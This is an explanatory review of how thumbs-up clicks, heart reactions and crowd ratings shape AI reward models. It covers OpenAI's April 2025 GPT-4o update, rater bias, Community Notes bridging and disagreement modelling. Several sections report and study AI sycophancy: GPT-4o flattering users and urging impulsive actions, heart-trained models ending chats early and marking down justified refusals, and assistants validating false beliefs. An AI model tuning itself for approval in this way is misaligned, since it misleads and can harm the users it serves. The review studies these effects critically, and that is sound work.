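OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train its models, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Before a launch, it also runs A/B tests, giving a small group of users the new model and looking at their clicks, side-by-side choices and product use. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight it gives the clicks relative to its other training signals.

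Meta has published more detail about an experiment with heart reactions, described below. Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users rate them, and its researchers have used these rated conversations to study which ones people approve of.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

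OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. The A/B test had the same weakness as held-out labels, because it measured users' approval, which had also helped to train the model.

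OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback the next day. It said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and let volunteers try some models earlier.

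The episode shows that clicks can enter training and that a popular model can still be bad. It is weaker evidence that the clicks caused the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the updated model with a version trained without the clicks. Calm people can enjoy flattery too, so users' moods may have had little to do with the sycophancy.

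### Do angry users give lower ratings?

The best experimental evidence on emotion comes from customer service. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, asked people to imagine that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. In the version meant to cause anger, the delivery had also been late, and customer service had kept them on hold and passed them from one person to another. Everyone then had the same scripted chat, either with a plain automated service or with "Jamie", who had a name and a face. The 197 participants in the analysis rated the chat from one to five stars on five qualities:

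| Chatbot | Neutral story | Angry story |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.16 | 2.58 |
| Human-like | 3.44 | 2.09 |

The angry story lowered ratings by an average of about one star (roughly 0.8 standard deviations). Part of that drop may have been a fair judgment of the company, because the story described slow, poor service and the five qualities included speed and customer service. Someone angry about something unrelated might not mark the chatbot down as much.

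If anger lowered every rating equally, it might do little harm to a reward model. The model's input includes the conversation, so it could learn that angry conversations get low ratings, and training would then favour the better responses within each conversation. It is more troubling that anger seems to have changed what people wanted from the chatbot, because that change doesn't cancel out when responses are compared. Angry participants rated the human-like chatbot 0.49 stars lower than the other one, while neutral participants rated it 0.28 stars higher, though that increase was not statistically significant.

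Other bad moods may have different effects. When Crolic and colleagues ran the same experiment with a sad story, participants gave the human-like chatbot 2.53 stars and the plain one 1.90.

Data from real customers showed a much weaker link between anger and ratings. The researchers analysed 461,689 chats with a phone company's chatbot in 2016 and 2017, using the share of angry words to measure anger. Anger alone had no significant effect on ratings. Angrier customers gave lower ratings only when they also addressed the chatbot by name, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05). Customers rated 7.5% of the chats, and angrier customers were slightly less likely to leave a rating. Counting angry words is a crude measure, though, and some of the anger arose from the chat itself.

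The experiment shows that the same chat can get quite different ratings depending on what the user has just been through. However, these chatbots were much simpler than current language models, and the experiment collected star ratings rather than preference labels.

### What a model learns from hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on real users' reactions. People who use Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a response, and they do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, 10% of which had one. They then trained versions of a Llama model with different weights on the heart score, alongside fixed weights on helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users:

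| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The changes in style were easier to see. Both heart-trained versions became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished talking.

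The goodbyes probably arose because users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model treated every message without a heart as a negative example, so it learned when people give hearts as well as which answers they like. It also tended to give justified refusals low scores and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

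This is direct evidence that the circumstances in which users give feedback can change a trained model. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where feelings probably matter most, although Han and colleagues didn't measure anyone's mood.

### Complaints, praise and regret

Companies can also learn from users' replies to a model, such as "great job" or "that's wrong". *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such replies in two public collections of chats. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising models for going along with requests the models should have refused.

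They then trained two small models to favour responses that had received praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. Mistral-7B improved on a short, simple benchmark, from 3.09 to between 3.88 and 5.08 depending on the collection. Vicuna-7B hardly changed on that benchmark and got worse on a harder one, falling from 26.0 to between 21.3 and 24.3. The researchers' automatic feedback detector also added noise. In conversations that people had labelled completely, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

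Complaints can be misleading too. *WildReward* (2026) describes users objecting when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. But refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues examined, so they can account for only a little of the noise.

People may also approve of an answer that later harms them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. They looked for conversations in which Claude's help could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a message to an ex-partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted on the advice, for instance by sending such a message, approved much less often than average and often showed signs of regret. But users who had come to believe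 something false still approved more often than average, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

The reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce this approval. The researchers generated 32 responses to each of 360 test prompts and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to select the highest-scoring ones. This didn't much change the rate of potentially harmful help.

### Agreement as a bias in the labels

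Sycophancy can start as a bias in preference labels, when raters favour responses that match their own views or those of the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find the agreeable response kinder, or may share the user's mistaken belief and think the response is right. Shared mistaken beliefs should matter most when users rate answers to their own questions, because the rater is then the user. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

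Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that sycophancy differs from rater state bias. Sycophancy depends on how a response relates to the user's belief, whereas a strained rater might prefer a soothing response even if the user had expressed no belief. A single click could reflect both the user's preference for agreement and their strain.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then used those features to predict which response the crowd workers had preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favoured truthful responses.

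Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared ordinary users with recruited raters. In Chatbot Arena, real users vote on pairs of responses. HH-RLHF used crowd workers who judged as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries. An AI judge scored how strongly each response validated the user's claim. The last column shows how much more often the preferred response was the more validating one than the less validating one, when the user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that the judge considered invalid:

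| Dataset | Preferred response more validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, the more validating response won about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. Overall, real users favoured agreement no more than crowd workers playing the part of users did. The two groups differed when users made bad moral claims, where agreement is most likely to do harm.

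We can't attribute that difference to the raters alone, because the datasets also contain different prompts and responses. Some categories may also include little more than 100 examples. Much of the agreement was justified. In Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, the gap was about 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

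Even a modest bias can grow during training if agreeing responses get higher rewards, as Shapira and colleagues' analysis shows. They also derive the smallest correction that would stop the growth, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. With λ as the strength of the KL penalty, the amount to subtract is

c = λ × ln(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/λ) over the starting model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over its correcting ones. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. If λ is 0.1 and m₁ is 3.3 times m₀, the penalty is about 0.12.

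The researchers haven't tested this exact correction in training, and it requires software that reliably detects agreement. It also works only where someone can establish that the user is wrong, which is possible for a date or a calculation but rarely for a view on gun control.

### How agreement becomes a partisan signal

Users' feedback can reflect their politics even if they never state their party. Someone who asks "Why won't politicians stand up to the gun lobby?" or "Why do politicians keep attacking gun owners?" has revealed a view. If each user rewards agreement, the reward model can learn to favour opposite answers to the two questions. Shapira and colleagues point out that this bias towards agreement can favour both sides of an issue at once.

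Suppose, with invented figures, that users prefer their own side's answer 80% of the time. When the question reveals the user's side, the reward model learns a score gap of

ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

in favour of that side, whatever the mix of users. When the question is neutral, the mix matters. If 70% of the feedback comes from the left, the left-leaning answer wins

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%

of comparisons, a score gap of about 0.49. Everyone who asks the neutral question, including conservatives, would then tend to get the left-leaning answer. An even mix of users would remove the lean on neutral questions, but the model would still tell each side what it wanted to hear.

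The experiment in which Törnberg and colleagues trained models on evenly mixed feedback offers some support for this. The political margins of Mistral's answers to Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.05 to 0.08 on average. But the prompts stated each simulated user's party, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would learn from wording alone. The mix of users may also be uneven in practice, since partisans differ somewhat in which chatbots they choose.

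### What a large crowd can cancel

Han and colleagues make a good case for using this feedback anyway. Paid raters follow researchers' guidelines, and their priorities may differ from those of users. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart-based reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. A 10-point increase in the share of hearts on a new user's first day was also associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

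A large and varied group of users also avoids some of the errors that a single workforce shares. Users have no common vendor, shift or supervisor, so one person's bad day can offset another's good one. The 1,000 raters in the earlier example were equivalent to only about 48 independent raters, but 1,000 unrelated users would be equivalent to nearly 1,000. Users have also been doing different things before they rate an answer, so the effect of what they saw just before should mostly average out, and they have no company instructions on which political answers to mark down.

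But collecting feedback from many users can't cancel a tendency that most of them share, such as rewarding agreement or leaving a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. It also can't correct for the people who never click. An election or a service outage could put many users in a similar mood at once, although this would affect feedback collected all year less than labels from a single six-week contract.

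## Does pooling or balancing raters remove the bias?

Pooling ratings from many users doesn't remove a tendency that most of them share, so a company that wants less biased feedback has to change who rates or how it combines their labels. It could recruit a politically balanced panel, weight existing labels, require agreement between opposing groups, or spread the work over several vendors and months. The first three methods address differences between groups of raters, but only spreading the work does much about a mood or strain that affects everyone at once.

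### From a 60/40 panel to a balanced one

Suppose, with invented figures, that members of group A prefer a certain response to its rival with probability 0.9, and members of group B with probability 0.2. If group A supplies 60% of the labels, the share favouring the response is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

A panel with equal numbers from each group gives

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

Under the Bradley-Terry model, balancing the panel shrinks the score gap from about 0.49 to 0.20.

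A company that has already paid for the 60/40 labels can get the same 0.55 by weighting them. Each label counts in proportion to its group's share of the target population divided by its share of the panel, which is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for group A and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for group B. The price is a less precise estimate. If s is a group's share of the n labels and t is its share of the target population, another of Kish's formulas says that the weighted labels are worth roughly

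n / (sum of t²/s over the groups)

unweighted ones. A thousand labels from the 60/40 panel count as 960, which is a trivial loss. But if 90% of the labels came from group A, a thousand would count as only 360, and each label from group B would carry nine times the weight of one from group A. Anything that disturbed group B's few raters would then matter more. If a bad week raised their probability by 0.05, it would move the overall share by 0.005 without weights and by 0.025 with them.

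Weighting also corrects only for traits the company has recorded. A panel balanced by party may still be unbalanced on particular issues, and the Republicans who sign up for online labelling may differ from other Republicans.

Now suppose that some event, such as a frightening news story or a hard month at the vendor, raises both groups' probabilities by 0.05. The balanced panel gives

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60

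Balancing corrected the mix of raters but left the full 0.05 shift in place, and the score gap doubled to 0.41. No other mix would do better, because the event shifts every group equally. Balancing removes a state's effect only when the state pushes the groups in opposite directions by similar amounts, as an election result might.

Pooling feedback from different products has the same limit. Pooling made the copies that Törnberg and colleagues trained much more alike, but models trained on the same pool will also share any bias in it.

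Spreading the work across months and vendors reduces the effect of a passing event. If a company collects only a quarter of its labels in the bad month, the shift falls from 0.05 to 0.0125. Other months and vendors may have shifts of their own, but if these are independent and typically about 0.05 in size, their average over k batches will typically be about 0.05/√k. That is 0.025 with four batches and 0.0125 with sixteen. The gain depends on the batches being different. If four vendors all give their raters violent material and impossible deadlines, the raters may be under the same strain, and their labels may shift in the same direction.

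### Balanced crowds against professional fact-checkers

Preference labels have no correct answers to check against, so it is hard to tell whether a balanced panel is better or just different. In fact-checking, researchers can at least compare raters with professionals. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk judge the accuracy of 207 news articles, many of which Facebook's software had flagged as possibly misleading. Each person saw the headline and opening of 20 articles. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207.

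The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When raters could see who had published the article, the average of eight ratings from a politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which is not significantly lower. Without that information, the crowd needed 12 ratings per article to do as well. With 22 ratings and the publisher shown, the correlation reached 0.66. A crowd of 26 rated a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

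The comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it was, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them and therefore easier to match. The ratings of a fourth fact-checker who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with one another should correlate with their average at about 0.72. The crowd did well, but probably not quite as well as another professional would have.

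Political balance made less difference than one might expect. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26. Averaging had already removed much of the individual error. The main benefit of balance here may be legitimacy. In a survey that Allen and colleagues cite, half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and a balanced crowd is harder to accuse of favouring one party.

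Even politically one-sided groups can become more accurate if their members compare answers. In an experiment by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola, groups made up only of Democrats or only of Republicans answered questions such as how much unemployment had changed under Barack Obama. Members could revise their answers after seeing estimates from others in their group. Individual answers became 35% more accurate, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019). The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although Democrats and Republicans had no contact with each other in the experiment.

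Copying this for preference labels would be risky. The participants had a reason to be accurate, and the questions had right answers. Raters who discussed which of two replies was kinder would have no right answer to move towards, and their labels would become less independent.

People behave in a more partisan way when they choose what to judge. Birdwatch, an early version of Community Notes, let users of Twitter (now X) write notes correcting posts and rate one another's notes. In 2022, Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors tended to rate notes by their own side as helpful and notes by the other side as unhelpful. Their flags still had some value. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. But requiring only one fact-checker to agree is a lenient test, and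 it can't show which misleading tweets contributors left unflagged because they liked the message.

### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Birdwatch originally displayed a note if a large enough share of raters found it helpful, so one side could get a note displayed if enough of its members rated it. In February 2022, it switched to bridging, which uses an algorithm to select notes that people who usually disagree both rate as helpful.

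The algorithm uses no information about anyone's party. It starts from the ratings, with "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have given fewer than ten. It then fits a formula that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale centered on zero. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm finds the values that best predict all the ratings, which puts people who judge notes alike close together. In practice, the scale runs roughly from the political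 left to the political right.

The fitting also penalises large values, five times as strongly for iₙ as for the positions. The model therefore explains ratings by viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high iₙ only if people like it more than their viewpoints would predict. X publishes a note if its iₙ reaches about 0.40 and it passes further checks, one of which excludes notes whose position is too far to either side.

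The earlier figures show how this differs from a simple average. Suppose that μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, group A sits at +1 and group B at −1, and the penalties are small enough to ignore. If group A gives a note an average of 0.9 and group B gives it 0.2, then

0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.9

0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.2

so iₙ and fₙ are both 0.35. A second note that both groups rate at 0.65 has an iₙ of 0.45 and an fₙ of zero. If 90% of the raters come from group A, the first note averages 0.83 and the second only 0.65, so a simple average would favour the divisive one. The bridging rule publishes only the second.

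In this simple case, iₙ equals the balanced average minus μ. Bridging works much like weighting, except that it infers the groups from past ratings instead of asking people about their politics. It is just as vulnerable to a mood that everyone shares. If an event raised both groups' ratings of the first note by 0.05, iₙ would rise to 0.40 and X would publish the note, because a shared mood looks the same as agreement in the ratings. A mood that raised the ratings of every note equally would increase μ and leave iₙ unchanged.

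### Did the new rule make people less partisan?

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Under the old rule, a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful. After the switch, the estimated positions of contributors and notes split less clearly into two camps. A measure of how cleanly people's ratings of one another divided them into opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but these interactions followed the division between groups less closely.

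The changes also appeared among people who took part in both periods, so newcomers can't explain all of them. There was no comparison group, so other changes on the platform could have contributed. X had also told contributors about the new rule in a banner, and they may have adapted to it. New contributors earn the right to write notes partly by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus, so some of them may have started to predict what others would accept. A company that paid its raters for agreeing with the other side could likewise get labels that look less partisan but no longer record what the raters prefer.

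It is less clear that the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The paper's discussion still associates the switch with more helpful notes.

Other research suggests that the notes are accurate and influential. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the system at X, cites a study in which 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and two others in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 46% and 62%. X also publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can check the system's decisions, which they can't do with the preference data behind a commercial chatbot. *Request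 a Note* (2025) reports rerunning the algorithm and getting the same status for 99.7% of notes.

### What the agreement rule leaves out

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters had reached a consensus, favourable or not, on only 11.5% of notes, while the rest still needed more ratings. Bertani and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and that the note appears 26 hours after the post on average, when most of the sharing is over.

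For a preference dataset, the equivalent rule would keep a comparison only if both groups favoured the same response. It would discard the comparison in which group A favours one response at a rate of 0.9 and group B at 0.2, along with most others on contested subjects. The reward model would still have to score responses on those subjects, and would do so by extrapolating from comparisons both groups agreed on, such as those about recipes or travel plans. Dropping the contested labels therefore doesn't make the model neutral on those subjects.

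A rule can also require agreement across the wrong divide. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that it needed a second scale, largely independent of the left-right one, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

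Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have published them. But a model with one scale records the unpublished notes only as unpopular, and loses the information that people at one end of the second scale find them helpful. A panel balanced by party could have a similar problem. It might contain equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans but hardly anyone who distrusts doctors, and the company would not notice unless it had asked raters about this.

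The crowd is also less broad than its size suggests. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues found in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran the algorithm without a small fraction of these active raters, the set of published notes changed substantially. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes work in which a few low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Researchers who run a paid panel can prevent a few raters from having this much influence by assigning items at random and limiting how many each person labels.

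X seems to publish a smaller share of Community Notes from small language communities because too few people rate them. It publishes 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%.

### Training language models on cross-group approval

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using these ratings to train language models to write notes. A reward model would predict how various kinds of raters would judge a draft, and the bridging formula would turn those predictions into an expected iₙ to use as the reward. They call this method reinforcement learning from community feedback. Unlike ordinary RLHF, it rewards approval across viewpoints instead of approval by whoever happened to rate.

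Li and colleagues also expected that training would favour persuasive but inaccurate notes if raters sometimes found them helpful. Training could also lead a model to write in a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding some novelty as well.

X now has a system of this general kind. Miller and colleagues describe an AI writer that draws partly on a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. The AI writer proposes notes, and people still decide which ones appear. In June 2026, the AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to the public, while using 22% of raters' judgements.

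It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the training, because other models screen the drafts before submission and the system withdraws notes that seem unlikely to win agreement, sometimes after only three ratings. Miller and colleagues also describe the Grok training only briefly and don't say whether the reward was the bridging score. The early withdrawals save volunteers' time, but they probably also remove some notes that would have won agreement later.

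An independent field test suggests that broad approval can vary in strength between political groups. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI writer from prompts, web searches and quality filters, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones using 108,169 ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, their estimates imply that the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters could see that an AI had written the notes, which may have affected some groups more than others. In a training run, an overall gain like this would count as progress, even though right-leaning raters scored the AI notes hardly any higher.

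### Balanced for whom?

Balance requires a target population, and statistics can't supply one. A company might aim for the national electorate, its own users, or everyone its model affects. If 70% of its users resemble group A, the response in the earlier example wins 69% of comparisons among users but 55% in an evenly split panel. If a third of the population belongs to neither group and prefers the response with probability 0.4, giving all three groups equal weight produces

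(0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.50

and the preference disappears. None of these figures is the unbiased one. A company could put off the choice by training a model that keeps the groups' judgements apart, but it would still have to decide whose judgement to use for each answer.

Splitting raters evenly between two parties suits the US better than most places. Allen and colleagues point out that their method benefits from the US having about as many Democrats as Republicans. Where one group is much larger, a representative crowd could approve falsehoods about a minority, and weighting the labels to match the population would preserve the majority's advantage.

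Balancing the panel may also seem to give false answers the same weight as true ones. Suppose the response in the example states the unemployment rate correctly and the other doesn't. Group A chooses the correct response 90% of the time, which alone would produce a score gap of about 2.2, but the balanced panel reduces the gap to 0.2. If group B chose the correct response less than 10% of the time, the false one would score higher.

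The fact-checking results are fairly reassuring on this point, since replacing the balanced crowd with Democrats brought no clear gain. The crowd was also not significantly worse at telling true articles from untrue ones in politics than in other subjects. But those people were rating accuracy, and raters who choose the response they prefer may care less about accuracy. An unbalanced panel is risky too, because a company rarely knows in advance which party's members will be right about a given question.

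A panel with equal numbers of raters from each side may not judge both sides equally either. Nudo and colleagues cite a study in which Community Notes contributors flagged Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats', and the raters' own bias could not fully explain the difference. If one party's politicians make more false claims in a given period, a reward model that scores both sides' claims equally has learned something false. It makes more sense to check answers directly where possible and have the balanced panel judge tone, emphasis and what to include.

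## Does modelling disagreement work better than averaging it?

Even with a balanced panel, the reward model gives each response a single score, which can't show whether raters disagreed. In the 60/40 example, the overall figure of 62% combined 90% in one group with 20% in the other, but raters who all mildly favoured the response could have produced the same figure. Disagreement modelling tries to distinguish these cases by predicting how judgements vary between raters. It can help a developer find contested responses and notice a minority's objections, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement the language model should follow. Most versions also treat each rater's preferences as fixed, so they can misclassify the effects of a temporary mood as a lasting difference of opinion.

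### Contested pairs that look like agreed ones

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual raters' labels from two datasets that had been public only in merged form. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the differences between scores as preferences. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs where raters gave only ties and slight preferences.

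The researchers then read a sample of the contested pairs and looked for reasons for the disagreement. The table lists some of these reasons, and a pair could have more than one.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
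| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preference, not mistakes. Their analysis shows that reasonable people could differ about these pairs, but it does not show that the same person would make the same choice a week later. Some of the apparent preference could therefore come from a passing state, such as the rater's mood.

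They also trained reward models on each dataset, some on merged labels and some on every rater's label. Both kinds scored contested pairs much like agreed ones. For example, a model trained on HelpSteer2's merged scores rated two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly disagreed. Training on every rater's label generally made the gaps smaller, but contested pairs still didn't stand out.

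The size of the gap therefore did not help identify contested pairs. Bradley-Terry models ranked a strongly contested pair as more contested than another pair only 44 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. One reason may be that a small gap can occur either when raters are split or when they all find the responses about equally good.

AI judges had the same weakness. One picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When raters disagreed about whether a model should refuse, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model deliberately designed to refuse whenever some people would object could therefore score poorly on a benchmark that uses such a judge. Zhang and colleagues propose removing contested prompts from general benchmarks.

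### Predicting a spread of scores

Before that study, Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed replacing each response's score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each response, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. Training adjusts the averages and spreads to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Another version predicts the probability of each of several fixed score levels.

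They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model didn't know which instruction a rater had followed. When it learned from one kind of label, differences between responses accounted for 77 to 89% of the variation in its predicted scores. When it learned from both kinds, the share fell to 53%, a sign that something outside the text was affecting the labels.

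The spread of scores can also change which response ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution, which penalises responses that some raters would strongly reject. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Using this rule with the fixed score levels reduced that to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. On political prompts, the same rule would presumably favour answers that few people on either side strongly reject.

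However, labels that record only the winner give little information about the spread, because doubling every average and every spread in the formula leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained on the grades that developers usually discard. Their model treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. It learns to match the mixture of grades that raters gave.

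Suppose two responses have the same average score. If the difference between their scores has a spread of 0.5, about 68% of raters should call a tie and almost none should have a strong preference. If the spread is 3, only 13% should call a tie, and 62% should have a strong preference, half in each direction. Labels that record only which response a rater prefers would split evenly in both cases.

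The grades made a clear difference. In this table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Average and spread, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Average and spread, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
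| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Graded labels improved detection without reducing accuracy, but even the best detector would miss many contested pairs.

A bell curve also poorly describes the ratings of a response that half the raters love and half hate, because it puts most ratings in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks, and finds more of them on examples where people disagree more strongly. *MixDPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to DPO by letting the strength of preferences vary. It reports preserving subgroups' preferences better while staying competitive overall.

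### One prediction for each rater

A spread shows that people disagree but not who they are. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes an earlier approach that gives each rater a separate output. A shared language model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each rater turns those numbers into a prediction of that rater's label. Training compares the predictions with whatever labels exist for the text. The developer can then combine the predictions, for instance by majority vote.

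The researchers tested this method on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech. It scored 59.5 out of 100 at predicting the majority label, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. A model trained directly on majority votes scored 57.3. Training a separate model for each rater scored only 53.5, because each model was trained on just one person's labels.

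These raters had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. On an emotion dataset with 82 raters, some of whom had given fewer than 100 labels, the method beat majority-vote training on only two of six emotions. It did better on four of six when the researchers kept only raters with more than 1,000 labels, though most differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used far fewer labels per person. Its model predicts how toxic each of 17,280 raters would find a new comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the raters had labelled only about 20 comments, so the model also learns from people with similar recorded characteristics, including political affiliation.

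The developer specifies a jury, such as six liberals and six conservatives. The software draws many juries of that kind from the raters, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. Its predictions of individual raters' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that gave one answer for everyone.

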